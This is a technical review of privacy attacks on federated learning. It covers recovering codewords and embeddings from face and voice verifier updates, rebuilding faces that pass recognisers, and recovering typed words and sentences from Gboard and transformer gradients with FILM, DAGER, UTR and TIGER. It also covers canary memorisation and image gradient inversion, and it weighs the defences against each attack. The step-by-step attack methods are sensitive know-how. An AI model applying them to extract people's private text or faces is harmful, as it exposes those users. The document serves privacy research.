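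Hosseini and colleagues tested FedUV on 1,000 speakers from the VoxCeleb collection, 1,000 celebrities from CelebA and 1,000 people's handwriting. Each simulated phone had 25 two-second voice clips, 20 face photos or 50 handwriting samples for training. Ten phones took part in each of 20,000 rounds. FedUV performed about as well as FedAwS, and it did better with longer codewords. Ordinary training, in which everyone's class vectors are shared, usually beat both, especially when the verifier had to accept more than 90% of genuine attempts.

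All the methods accepted over 80% of genuine attempts while accepting fewer than 10% of impostors. These rates are a fair basis for comparing the methods, but a lock that accepted close to one stranger in ten would be useless. The small networks and face photos of only 64 by 64 pixels probably account for some of the weak performance.

### Reading a codeword from an update

FedUV's advantage over FedAwS depends on the server never learning the codeword. The phone does not send the codeword, but the changes to $W$ that it does send can reveal it. This result comes from differentiating the loss used by Hosseini and colleagues, not from an experiment on a trained model, and the calculation does not appear in their work.

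The case without the rescaling step $\sigma$ is the simplest. As long as the loss is above zero, it equals $1-\tfrac1c v^TWg$, and its gradient for $W$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W}=-\frac1c\,v\,g^{T}.$$

Row $i$ of this gradient is the embedding multiplied by $-v_i/c$. Every row is therefore the same list of numbers with one of two signs, and the sign depends only on the codeword. Suppose that $c=4$, the codeword is $(1,-1,-1,1)$ and the embedding is $(2,1)$:

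| Row | Codeword entry | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (−0.50, −0.25) |
| 2 | −1 | (0.50, 0.25) |
| 3 | −1 | (0.50, 0.25) |
| 4 | 1 | (−0.50, −0.25) |

Anyone who sees these rows can tell that entries 1 and 4 of the codeword are equal and that entries 2 and 3 have the opposite sign, so the codeword must be $(1,-1,-1,1)$ or $(-1,1,1,-1)$. The server can tell which, because each real codeword begins with the ID that the server issued. It can then recover the embedding $(2,1)$ by multiplying the first row by −4.

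Training on more photos does not hide this pattern, because all the photos on the phone belong to one person and share one codeword. Their gradients add up to $-\tfrac1c v$ times the sum of the embeddings. The same holds when the phone takes several ordinary gradient steps before sending its update. Mixing examples from many classes would make the update harder to read, but each phone here has only one class.

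The rescaling step complicates the calculation. Write $s=\sigma(Wg)$ for the rescaled output and $\rho=\tfrac1c v^Ts$ for the match score. The gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W}=-\frac{(v-\rho s)\,g^{T}}{\sqrt c\,\lVert Wg\rVert}.$$

Now the sign of each row depends on $v_i-\rho s_i$. Early in training the match score is close to zero, so the difference is nearly the codeword. The next table shows the same codeword at an early stage, with a match score of 0.3, and a late stage, with a match score of 0.8.

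| Codeword entry | Output $s$, early | $v-\rho s$, early | Output $s$, late | $v-\rho s$, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.52 | 1.8 | −0.44 |
| −1 | −0.8 | −0.76 | −0.6 | −0.52 |
| −1 | 0.8 | −1.24 | −0.6 | −0.52 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 1.12 | 0.2 | 0.84 |

At the early stage, all four signs in the third column match the codeword. At the late stage, the first sign is wrong because the output has overshot its target in that row. But the output itself still has the correct sign there. The server can compute that sign because it has $W$ and can get the embedding's direction from the gradient, whose rows are all multiples of the embedding.

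Rescaling does not protect the codeword in this case, because the server can recover the whole codeword exactly from the gradient of a single photo. The server knows $s$, and it knows $v-\rho s$ up to a scale factor, so only that factor and $\rho$ are unknown. Because every entry of the codeword is 1 or −1, the server can try the possible signs for two rows, solve for the two unknowns, and check whether the remaining rows also come out as 1 or −1. As before, the ID determines the one remaining overall sign.

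In the experiments, a phone went through all its training examples before sending its update, and each example has its own output and match score, so the exact method no longer applies. This hardly matters in the early rounds, because the match scores are small and the shared codeword dominates the sum. Only an experiment could show how well an attacker would do later in training.

Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that FedUV inherits the known privacy leaks of federated learning, and they suggest adding noise to the gradients or using secure aggregation. Based on the calculation, FedUV appears to need one of these for its main claim to hold. Secure aggregation suits FedUV because the server needs only the sum of the phones' changes, although a sum over few phones can still reveal private information. Another method, DP-FedEmb, adds enough noise to hide a user's entire contribution.

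### Rotated and blended vectors

Kaga and colleagues object to FedUV for a different reason. Its codewords are random, so two people who look alike may get very different targets, which lowers accuracy. IPFed (Identity Protected Federated Learning) goes back to learned class vectors but hides them from the server, which spreads them apart.

In each round, a second server generates a random rotation matrix $r$ and sends it to all the phones. Each phone multiplies its class vector by $r$ and sends the result to the main server, which pushes the rotated vectors apart and returns them. The phone then undoes the rotation. This works because a rotation changes no distances:

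$$\lVert r(w_a-w_b)\rVert=\lVert w_a-w_b\rVert .$$

The push depends only on the differences between vectors, so the main server makes the same corrections as in FedFace, but in a rotated space. In tests by Kaga and colleagues, IPFed scored 75.70% on IJB-A and 80.73% on IJB-C, while FedFace scored 74.76% and 79.77%. Since the two methods are mathematically equivalent, these gaps of about one point probably reflect chance differences between training runs. IPFed gained at most about 1.5 points over no extra training on any of the three tests, so the results don't clearly show that training on the extra 1,000 people helped.

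The privacy argument assumes that an attacker gets into only one place: a phone, the main server or the second server. This is a strong assumption, because every phone receives the same rotation. A company that runs the main server could enrol one phone of its own, read $r$ from it in each round and recover everybody's class vector. Kaga and colleagues analysed the protection only in theory and left testing it against attacks for future work.

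The main server can calculate how similar any two participants are even without knowing the rotation, because the rotation preserves all the distances. *Accurate and Private Diagnosis of Rare Genetic Syndromes from Facial Images* (Ünal, Baykara and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that deliberately uses this kind of information. Hospitals mask the embeddings of patients' faces in a way that still lets a central computer calculate how similar each pair is, so that doctors can find patients who may have the same syndrome. This information has no such use in a phone lock, but it could suggest which customers are related.

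FedHide takes the push away from the server and gives it back to the phones. Each phone publishes a stand-in for its class vector, and everyone else's phone pushes away from the stand-in. To make one, the phone finds the $K$ published stand-ins closest to its true class vector $w$, averages them, and rescales the average to length 1. It then mixes this average $n$ with the true vector,

$$\bar w'=\alpha w+(1-\alpha)\,n,$$

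and rescales the result to length 1 as well. A small $\alpha$ means that very little of the true vector remains.

Park and Yun measured leakage as the share of stand-ins closer to their owner's true class vector than to anyone else's. They trained on 1,211 speakers from VoxCeleb1 and 8,631 people from VGGFace2, a collection of face photos, and tested on people who had not taken part in training. The table shows the error rate at the threshold where the verifier wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equally often.

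| Method | Voice error | Voice leakage | Face error | Face leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAwS | 12.3% | 100% | 9.5% | 100% |
| Class vectors with light random noise | 14.9% | 99.3% | 12.4% | 93.8% |
| FedHide, $\alpha=0.1$ | 11.9% | 27.8% | 10.5% | 18.9% |
| FedHide, $\alpha=0.01$ | 14.3% | 1.5% | 12.3% | 0.4% |

For both FedHide rows, $K$ is 10 for voices and 20 for faces. Blending is clearly better than random noise here. With $\alpha=0.01$, it lowers accuracy about as much as light noise does, but it cuts the measured leakage to nearly zero, whereas light noise hides almost nobody.

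However, the measure covers only an attacker who looks for the nearest match. A server that knows how FedHide works could also search its full list of stand-ins for the $K$ whose average best fits a new one. If it finds the right ones, it knows $n$, and the only missing number is the length of the mixture before the last rescaling. Because the true vector has length 1, there are at most two possible answers. A small $\alpha$ may make the search easier, because the stand-in then lies very close to the average of its neighbours. Park and Yun concede that an attacker who monitors the exchange might recover the true vectors in roughly this way, and that they offer no privacy guarantee.

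### From an embedding back to a face

For a long time, researchers could rebuild only blurry faces from leaked embeddings, but image generators now produce clearer ones. In *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model*, Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2024) used Arc2Face, an existing generator trained on 42 million photos to draw a face from an embedding. Arc2Face works only with embeddings from one recogniser, so they added an adapter that converts other recognisers' embeddings into that form.

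The adapter is a single 512-by-512 matrix, because each embedding has 512 numbers. To train it, the attacker runs public face photos through both recognisers and finds the matrix that best converts one set of embeddings into the other. With 10,000 photos this took six seconds on one consumer graphics card, and even 1,000 photos gave good results. The attacker must be able to run photos through the recogniser under attack, but does not need its parameters.

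Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues then submitted the rebuilt faces to six recognisers, each set to accept 0.1% of impostors. The recognisers accepted between 67% and 96% of the LFW faces rebuilt from their own embeddings. When the faces were rebuilt from photos that 150 people had taken with mobile devices, every recogniser accepted at least 98.6%. ArcFace, a widely used recogniser, accepted 95.7% of the rebuilt LFW faces, compared with 96.4% of second real photos of the same people.

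Faces rebuilt from ArcFace embeddings also worked against the other five recognisers, with success rates from 53% to 92% on LFW. A leak from one system can therefore let an attacker into another where the same person is enrolled. Some of the rebuilt faces had the wrong age or ethnicity, and the attack worked less well on extreme poses and expressions, though many such images still passed.

The server in FedAwS or FedFace has what this attack requires, since it holds the class vectors and can run the network. The experiments used embeddings of single photos, not class vectors. But a class vector in FedFace starts as an average of such embeddings and training keeps it close to them, so the attack would probably work on it too. The server in FedUV would be in a similar position if it read an embedding from an update.

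One defence is to store or send only part of each embedding, for example by splitting it across several servers so that a single break-in yields only part of it. Han, Li and Denzler (2026) tested this in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, using another generator and a slightly more complex adapter. They replaced the missing numbers with zeros and ran the attack unchanged. When less than 30% of the numbers remained, the reconstructed faces had visible flaws, but 32.5% of them still got past ArcFace. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) also notes earlier work that reconstructed faces accurately from partial embeddings.

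A second approach is to scramble the embedding before storing it. Han and colleagues attacked three such schemes by training the adapter directly on scrambled embeddings. As a control, they fed ordinary embeddings to the generator without an adapter. The table shows the share of generated faces that each of four recognisers accepted, at thresholds that let through 1% of impostors.

| Embeddings | MobileFace | ElasticFace | GhostFaceNet | ArcFace |
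|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not scrambled | 98.3% | 90.7% | 66.5% | 76.9% |
| MLP-Hash | 82.1% | 54.7% | 56.5% | 71.6% |
| SlerpFace | 79.4% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 15.4% |
| PolyProtect | 50.3% | 7.1% | 5.6% | 15.4% |
| Control without adapter | 7.5% | 4.2% | 5.1% | 11.4% |

PolyProtect and SlerpFace brought three of the recognisers close to the control, so they removed most of what the attack needs. The exception was MobileFace, a lightweight recogniser suited to phones, which accepted at least half of the faces under every scheme.

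All these figures come from feeding image files directly into a recogniser. An attacker with a stolen phone would have to get the image past its camera, which neither study tested. Han and colleagues ran their images through software that detects fakes and found that it easily rejects the blurry faces produced by older methods, while realistic ones are more likely to pass.

MLP-Hash did poorly because Han and colleagues scrambled everybody's embeddings with the same random numbers, although the scheme is meant to use different ones for each person. The adapter therefore had to learn only one conversion. This matters for training too, because IPFed applies one rotation to everybody in a given round. A rotation is just a matrix, which is simpler than MLP-Hash, so even the single-matrix adapter of Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues could learn to undo it from enough matching pairs of photos and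 rotated embeddings.

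## How a keyboard model reveals what was typed

The labels that leak from a keyboard model's updates are the words the user typed, and an attacker can sometimes put them back in order. The model has no class for any person, so it contains no face or voice for an attacker to reconstruct.

Suliman and Leith demonstrated this on the next-word model they had extracted from Gboard. Their attacker knows the parameters the server sent to a phone and those the phone sent back. An honest-but-curious server has both if it can see that phone's update separately. The results describe Gboard as researchers studied it in 2022 and 2023, when Suliman and Leith found no secure aggregation in the app. Google has since changed how it trains these models.

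### Reading the words from the output layer

Each position in a text counts as one training example, and its correct class is the next word the user typed. For a text with $N$ positions, the batch gradient for the bias of word $k$ is therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k}=\sum_{t=1}^{N}p_{t,k}-m_k,$$

where $p_{t,k}$ is the probability of word $k$ at position $t$ and $m_k$ is the number of times the user typed it. A negative gradient proves that the user typed the word.

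The sum of a word's probabilities across the text is its expected count, so the gradient is negative when the user typed the word more often than expected. Suppose a text has 100 positions and the model gives "the" an average probability of 5%. The expected count is five, so if the user typed "the" three times, the gradient is +2 and the attack misses it. If "private" has an average probability of 0.01%, typing it once gives a gradient of −0.99, so the attack detects it. The attack is most reliable for unusual words, which are often the most revealing.

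In Suliman and Leith's example, a phone trains once, with a learning rate of 0.001, on its only text, "learning online is not so private". Exactly six of the 9,502 dictionary entries then have the sign that marks a typed word. The table gives the gradients that their figures imply, with entry numbers from Suliman (2026), *A Study of Privacy Preservation in Machine Learning Systems*.

| Word | Dictionary entry | Gradient for its bias | Change in its bias |
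|---|---|---|---|
| learning | 7437 | −0.9952 | +0.0009952 |
| online | 4904 | −0.9942 | +0.0009942 |
| is | 209 | −0.9979 | +0.0009979 |
| not | 1808 | −0.9941 | +0.0009941 |
| so | 26 | −0.9966 | +0.0009966 |
| private | 6314 | −0.9952 | +0.0009952 |

All the gradients are close to −1 because the user typed each word once and the model had hardly expected any of them.

The last column of the published table lists the changes as negative and describes them as the updated parameters minus the original ones. This must be a slip, because training subtracts the learning rate times the gradient, so a gradient of −0.9952 changes the bias by −0.001 × (−0.9952) = +0.0009952. A positive change also fits the purpose of training, which should make a word more likely if the user typed it. The printed values equal the learning rate times the gradient, which is the original parameters minus the updated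 ones. The attack works either way, but anyone who repeats it should look for biases that went up.

In a larger test, Suliman and Leith simulated phones with 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 sentences from a collection of American text messages. Each sentence had four words, the average length in Gboard's training data. They scored the recovered words by F1, which falls if the attack misses typed words or returns wrong ones. The score stayed high regardless of the amount of text or whether the phone took one training step or many. Splitting the text into mini-batches of 32 sentences, with a training step after each, made no difference. The server receives only the total change, which still includes the steps for all the mini-batches.

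The main limit on the attack was the model's dictionary. The model replaces slang, unusual names and other words outside its dictionary with a single "unknown" entry, so the attacker can't tell which words were typed there. Suliman and Leith suggest that developers could improve privacy by choosing the dictionary carefully.

### Putting the words in order

To find the order of the recovered words, Suliman and Leith use the updated model, because training on the user's sentences has made those sentences more likely:

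1. Start a sentence with one of the recovered words.
2. Run the updated model to get a probability for every possible next word, and discard the words that are not on the recovered list.
3. Add the most likely remaining word, and continue until the sentence is complete.
4. Repeat the procedure with each of the other recovered words as the start.

This produces one candidate sentence for each recovered word, which is far more than the user typed. The attacker then compares how surprising each candidate is to the model before and after training. The measure is log-perplexity, which adds up the surprise at each word:

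$$PP_\theta(x)=-\sum_i \log \Pr\nolimits_\theta(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

With $\theta_0$ for the original parameters and $\theta_1$ for the updated ones, a candidate's score is its relative drop in log-perplexity:

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{PP_{\theta_0}(x)-PP_{\theta_1}(x)}{PP_{\theta_0}(x)}.$$

Suppose the original model gives each of the four words in an unusual sentence a probability of 0.01, and the updated model gives each 0.2. The log-perplexity falls from 18.4 to 6.4, giving a score of 65%. For a stock phrase that the user did not type, the probabilities might rise from 0.2 to 0.25, giving a score of only 14%. The stock phrase has the lower log-perplexity under the updated model, but the unusual sentence has the much larger drop, which suggests that it was in the training text. The attacker keeps the candidates with the highest scores. In the experiments, the number kept was the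 true number of sentences, which a real attacker would have to know or guess.

The reconstructed sentences became more accurate as the phone trained for 50, 100 and then 1,000 passes over its text. A real phone has little reason to go over the same messages a thousand times, but the attacker can exaggerate a small update. If the phone took one step with learning rate $\eta$, then

$$\theta_1+s(\theta_1-\theta_0)=\theta_0-\eta(1+s)\nabla L.$$

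Setting $s=99$ gives the model that the phone would have produced with a step 100 times as large. Suliman and Leith sometimes got high-quality sentences this way. Word order is therefore harder to recover from a one-step update than the words themselves.

Both attacks work much better on text than the older method of searching for an input whose gradient matches the observed one. That method came from work on images and relies on small adjustments to the input, which are possible with pixels but not with words. In Suliman and Leith's test, it was given the gradient of "how are you" and produced "how are venue" after 1,000 iterations.

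### How much noise it takes to hide the words

A phone can add random noise to its update before sending it. The noise pushes the changes for some words the user never typed across zero, so the attack returns false words along with the real ones. In one test with 256 sentences and 1,000 passes, it returned around 600 words, of which about 300 were in the text. But the changes for the real words were larger, so a simple cut-off removed most of the false words. With this cut-off, the attack worked almost as well as without noise, even when the noise added at each training step had a standard deviation of 0.1.

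This noise is smaller than it sounds because training multiplies it by the learning rate of 0.001. Suliman and Leith estimate that it adds up to less than 0.02 by the end. Noise added once to the final parameters had a stronger effect. Word recovery dropped sharply at a standard deviation of 0.01, and for one-step updates, recovery worked well only up to 0.0001. Noise of 0.1 also ruined the reconstructed sentences, but it made the model useless.

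Suliman and Leith conclude that local noise is an ineffective defence. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because they chose the noise by its size and did not calibrate it to a differential privacy guarantee. Enough noise does hide the words, but each phone has to add all of it alone if the server is to learn nothing from an individual update. Noise that the server adds after combining the updates does not hide the individual updates from the server.

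### Many phones, and whose words they are

*Re-evaluating the Privacy Benefit of Federated Learning* (Suliman, Leith and Halimi, 2023) tests whether the attack still works when the server sees only the sum of several phones' updates. Each simulated phone trained on 64 sentences from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. With Gboard's output layer, summing gave no apparent protection, and the server could still recover the typed words. When the researchers removed the biases from that layer, the attack became less effective as more phones took part.

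The gradient formula suggests why. The bias gradients contain only expected and typed counts, which add up across phones. Without biases, the server has only the gradients for the class vectors, where an embedding that changes at every position multiplies each contribution, so contributions from different texts blend together. Removing the biases is an easy defence, but it does not guarantee privacy.

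The experiment measured only recall, the share of typed words that the attack found. The sum still does not show who typed which word. A list of one person's words is far more sensitive, especially if the server can identify that person.

Suliman and colleagues also examined what a Google Pixel 4a sent to Google while Gboard was taking part in training. The app's reports about each training run included a precise time and device identifiers that Google could link to the phone's serial number and the owner's account, so Google could work out which user had taken part in which round. The training protocol also let a phone return the results of an eligibility check without combining them with those from other phones, which offered a way around aggregation. These findings describe what the 2023 system made possible, and there is no evidence that Google used it to read anyone's text.

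### Recovering text from larger models

Gboard's model was small and of an older type. Larger language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Tokens can spell out any name or number, so they don't hide parts of the text as Gboard's small dictionary did.

*Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents FILM, an early attack on transformers. FILM identifies the tokens in a user's text from the gradients of the model's input layer. This layer holds an embedding for every token, and only the embeddings of tokens in the text get a non-zero gradient. FILM then orders the tokens with beam search, which extends several promising sentences at once and keeps the most likely ones. Finally, it rearranges phrases and single tokens to improve the result.

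Gupta and colleagues tested FILM on OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, which they trained on Wikipedia text or on emails from the energy company Enron. The near-perfect recovery they report for a batch of one sentence describes the best cases, and the averages in the appendix to *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* are lower. These averages are ROUGE-1 scores from 0 to 100, which compare the words in the original and recovered text regardless of order. For Wikipedia text, FILM averaged 74 with batches of one sentence and 37 with batches of 128. It perfectly recovered 28% of names, dates and similar details at both batch sizes.

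Such reconstructions are hard to trust because their mistakes read fluently. One Enron email said that certain partnerships had cost the company $35 million, but the best reconstruction from a batch of 128 put the cost at over $1 billion. *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (2023) reports a similar problem in its own test of FILM. The reconstructed sentences closely resembled the training data, but none contained the sensitive details that the researchers had planted. The researchers suspect that the language model filled the gaps with plausible details from its earlier training.

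FILM also proposes a simple defense, freezing the input embeddings so that the phone never sends their gradients. When training started from the pretrained GPT-2, this barely raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, from 11.40 to 11.48 (lower is better). But when training started from random parameters, perplexity rose from 27 to 119.

### Exact recovery from the attention layers

Freezing the embeddings does not stop *DAGER* (2024), an attack that reads the gradients of the attention layers, where a transformer combines information from different tokens. Such a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$. If $Z$ is the input, with one row for each token, and $Q=ZW$ is the output, then

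$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=Z^{T}\frac{\partial L}{\partial Q}.$$

Each column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the token embeddings in $Z$. If the batch has fewer tokens than an embedding has numbers, these columns span only part of the embedding space. The embeddings of the user's tokens lie in that part, and those of other tokens almost certainly do not.

Suppose that each embedding has three numbers and the text has two tokens, with embeddings $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$. The attacker does not know which tokens these are, but sees two mixtures of their embeddings in the gradient, $(2,-1,1)$ and $(1,1,2)$. In both mixtures, the third number is the sum of the first two, so both lie in the plane where this is true. The attacker then checks whether each token in the vocabulary has an embedding in that plane. A token with embedding $(1,0,1)$ passes, while one with $(1,1,0)$ fails because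 1 + 1 is not 0.

This gives the tokens, and the second attention layer gives their order. In models that generate text, the input to that layer at any position depends only on the tokens up to that point. The attacker can therefore build a sentence one token at a time, keeping the extensions that pass a check against the layer's gradient. DAGER doesn't need to guess what sounds plausible, so it avoids FILM's invented details.

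*Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack, UTR, that extends the idea to adapters. These are small trainable modules that developers insert into a large model while leaving the rest unchanged, so phones need to train and send much less. The table compares average ROUGE-1 scores at three batch sizes. All the scores except FILM's are for film reviews.

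| Attack | Model | 16 texts | 64 texts | 128 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FILM (Wikipedia text) | GPT-2 | 38 | 34 | 37 |
| DAGER | GPT-2 | 100 | 3 | 0 |
| DAGER | LLaMa-2 7B | 100 | 98 | 99.7 |
| UTR | GPT-2 Large, with adapters | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| UTR | Qwen2.5-7B, with adapters | 100 | 100 | 100 |

DAGER fails once a batch has about as many tokens as the model's embeddings have numbers. That limit is about 768 tokens for GPT-2 and 4,096 for LLaMa-2, so a larger model can leak more text from a single update, even though one might expect an individual's data to matter less in a bigger model. Training for several steps didn't protect the text much either. After ten passes over 16 reviews in mini-batches of four, *DAGER* still reports a score of 95 for GPT-2.

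Adapters have a similar limit. Each one passes the embedding through a narrow layer, and Chen and colleagues prove that UTR can identify at most as many distinct tokens as this layer has neurons. If the layer has eight neurons, for example, the attack can identify at most eight distinct tokens. In their main tests, the layer was half as wide as the embedding, and narrower layers leaked less.

A malicious server may be able to avoid such limits. *MineGrad* (2026) attacks LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that represents the change to a layer as the product of two thin matrices. Earlier attacks worked only if the text had fewer tokens than the width of these matrices, called the rank. MineGrad removes this condition by having the server alter the pretrained model before sending it out. It assumes a stronger attacker than DAGER or UTR, which both work for a server that follows the procedure.

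Noise was DAGER's main weakness, because it tests whether an embedding lies exactly in the right part of the space. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces this yes-or-no test with a gradual search. It starts from a random embedding, moves it step by step towards that part of the space, then picks the nearest real token. The next table gives ROUGE-1 scores for Google's Gemma-3-4B, with texts of 16 tokens each.

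| Standard deviation of the noise | DAGER, 1 text | TIGER, 1 text | DAGER, 8 texts | TIGER, 8 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 94 | 99 | 86 | 92 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 97 | 0 | 84 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 94 | 0 | 28 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 71 | 0 | 19 |

These noise levels would have seemed safe if tested only against DAGER. A developer might also choose them, because the model's accuracy on a question-answering task hardly fell until the noise exceeded 0.01. With eight texts and moderate noise, however, TIGER fails to recover most of the text, and phones often train on more than eight. Kalikman and colleagues, like Suliman and Leith, varied the size of the noise, so the scores do not show how well the attack would work against a particular privacy guarantee. Chen and colleagues found noise strong enough to reduce UTR's recovery to under 2%, but it made the model unusable.

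### What the finished model remembers

Someone who never sees an update can still look for private text in the finished model. Suppose a single user has typed "the alarm code is 4921". The model can learn from thousands of people's messages that "code" often follows "alarm", but it can learn the number only from this user's message. If the model has memorised the string, anyone who types the first few words may get the code as a suggestion. A keyboard does not need to memorise the code to work, whereas a face recogniser has to learn what its users look like.

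Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced a standard way to measure this in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). A tester inserts an invented secret, called a canary, into the training text. After training, the tester ranks all possible secrets of the same form by how likely the model finds them. If there are $|R|$ possibilities, then

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|R|-\log_2(\text{rank of the canary}).$$

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. A canary ranked first has the maximum exposure, 13.3, and an attacker who tried the codes in order of likelihood would find it on the first guess. A canary ranked 5,000th has an exposure of 1, about what one would expect if the model had learned nothing about it.

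Small keyboard models seem to memorise less when phones train them together (federated training) than when they are trained on pooled text. Thakkar and colleagues found this in *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Federated Learning* (2021), which tested next-word models with canaries. Grouping the training text by user reduced memorisation most, and averaging over more data in each round reduced it further. This is probably because a secret from one user affects only one of the many updates in a round, and averaging dilutes it. The dictionary also helps, since a model limited to 9,502 whole words cannot suggest a password that is not among them. Neither effect guarantees privacy, and the model can still reveal a secret made of ordinary words.

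The evidence from Gupta and colleagues is less reassuring for larger models that developers fine-tune on users' text. Given the list of tokens from an update, their attack, FILM, could partly reconstruct Wikipedia sentences even before GPT-2 had trained on them, because GPT-2 could already predict how English sentences are usually worded. The attack scored 41 on ROUGE-L, which rewards words in the right order. After GPT-2 trained on the sentences, the score rose to 53, and the increase reflects what the model had memorised. This memorisation occurred even though they stopped training as soon as the model got worse on unseen text, which is the usual precaution against overfitting. Increasing the training set from 5,000 to 200,000 sentences made little difference to the attack. However, they simulated only one participant, so they could not measure how much averaging many users' updates dilutes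 each one.

Gupta and colleagues also ran the search without the list of tokens, which is closer to the situation of an attacker who has only the finished model. The search recovered much less of the text when the batch was small, and fewer names and other details at every batch size. The update therefore reveals more to an attacker who can get it, but the finished model is distributed to many more people. An attacker with influence over the training may also be able to make the model memorize more. *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* describes such an attack, which made a language model assign higher probabilities to the sensitive examples in its training data.

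## What updates to a general classifier reveal about photos and people

Updates to a photo classifier leak their labels, as a keyboard's updates do. A leaked word is part of the typed text, but the label "chair" doesn't show what the photo looks like. To recover the photo, the server has to reconstruct it from the rest of the update, which is hard with modern networks. It is often easier to learn something about the people in the photos or the person who took them.

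### Counting the objects in someone's photos

The server can often estimate how many photos of each kind a phone has. For $B$ photos with one label each, rearranging the formula for the batch gradient of a bias gives the number of photos in class $k$:

$$m_k=\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_{i,k}-\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k}.$$

The server has the gradient but has to estimate the total probability the model gave to the class. *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (Zhu, Huang and Xie, 2024) describes several ways to do this, such as running made-up images through the model. If the gradient for "dog" is −17 and the estimated total is 3, the phone had about 20 photos of dogs. When a phone takes many training steps, one method interpolates between the model the phone received and the one it sent back.

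A single photo label reveals little about the phone's owner, but the label counts for a whole phone give a rough profile of what that person likes to photograph.

### Searching for the photo behind an update

Gradient inversion looks for an image that would have produced the observed update, whereas model inversion looks for any image that the model scores as typical of a class. If gradient inversion succeeds, it reveals one particular photo, including people and objects not included in any label.

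Let $g^*$ be the gradient the phone sent, and $g(x)$ the gradient that a candidate image $x$ would produce with the same model and label. A common version of the attack minimises

$$1-\frac{g(x)\cdot g^*}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g^*\rVert}+\lambda\,\text{TV}(x).$$

The first two terms give the cosine distance, which is 0 if the gradients point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. $\text{TV}(x)$, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so minimising it favours smooth images over noise. $\lambda$ sets its weight. The attacker starts with random noise, computes the gradient it would produce, and changes every pixel slightly to reduce the whole expression. A typical attack repeats the last two steps about 10,000 times.

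The first attack of this kind, in 2019, worked on small, simple networks, and later versions rebuilt larger photos. But researchers often tested them on a single gradient, whereas real phones usually take many training steps before sending an update. Zhu and colleagues ran nine attacks in a more realistic simulation, and none was effective, even without defences, though many had produced good images from the gradient of a single photo. The best performer, Robbing the Fed, requires the server to insert two extra layers in front of the model, and these layers made the model train much worse.

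### Which networks resist

Because an attack may fail only for lack of effort, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, made the attack as easy as they could for an honest-but-curious server. In most of their tests, the phone took one training step on one photo, and the attacker knew the correct label. The table shows what the attack recovered from five widely used networks, using 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photos.

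| Network | Best reconstruction from one photo |
|---|---|
| Swin-T | Coarse shapes and colours |
| SwinV2-T | Traces of the overall colour |
| ConvNeXt-T | Traces of the overall colour |
| MaxViT-T | Almost pure noise |
| ViT-B/16 | Almost pure noise |

When the phone trained on two photos instead of one, the reconstruction from Swin-T also collapsed almost entirely into noise.

Valadi and colleagues also ran what they believe are the first such tests on object detectors, which locate several objects in a picture. They tried YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR. With ordinary training, the attack recovered only noise or a weak overall colour from each of them.

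Part of the explanation is batch normalisation, a step in which a network rescales its internal numbers by their mean and spread. During training, the network computes these from the current photos, so the rescaling depends on the photo the attacker is trying to recover, which makes recovery harder. A finished network uses fixed averages instead. When Valadi and colleagues had the phone compute its update with these fixed averages, YOLOv8-nano revealed a faint outline of the photo. A version of the older network ResNet18 that had resisted the attack also became vulnerable. However, YOLOv8 does not normally train this way. RetinaNet resisted the attack even with fixed averages, so batch normalisation can't be the only reason.

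Small design choices can matter as much as size. Valadi and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet18 that differ only in whether each block normalises its numbers before or after the main computation. They could reconstruct recognisable pictures only from the version that normalises before it.

A stronger version of the attack also used the averages that the phone sends back. By default, each returned average is 90% the old value, which the server already knows, and 10% the value for the phone's own photos. If the old average was 2.0 and the phone returns 2.3, the value for its photos must be 10 × 2.3 − 9 × 2.0 = 5.0. This improved the pictures recovered from the vulnerable ResNet18, but the attack still recovered nothing meaningful from the resistant one.

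A further test suggests that more computing power would not help an attacker much. The researchers moved in small steps from random noise to the true photo and compared each step with ten random steps of the same length. In 88% to 97% of the comparisons for the three detectors in ordinary training, at least one random step lowered the attacker's objective more than the correct step did. An attacker who starts from noise therefore has almost no way to tell which steps lead to the photo. On large photos, the test could not distinguish vulnerable networks from resistant ones.

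Valadi and colleagues conclude that reconstructing photos is "improbable in modern, performance-optimized configurations". Their evidence is good for the attacker they studied, because nearly every choice in their tests favoured the attack. But they tested only one photo in each setting and judged success partly by eye. Swin-T and SwinV2-T both leaked clear images after the researchers adapted them to 32-by-32-pixel pictures. Medical-imaging projects often use small networks and low resolutions too, so the conclusion does not cover them. It also does not cover an attacker who has an image generator trained on similar photos.

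### Giving the server more control

In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) give the server such a generator and also let it choose a more revealing model. They attack a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The phones fine-tune it with LoRA, so they send back changes to only a small share of the parameters.

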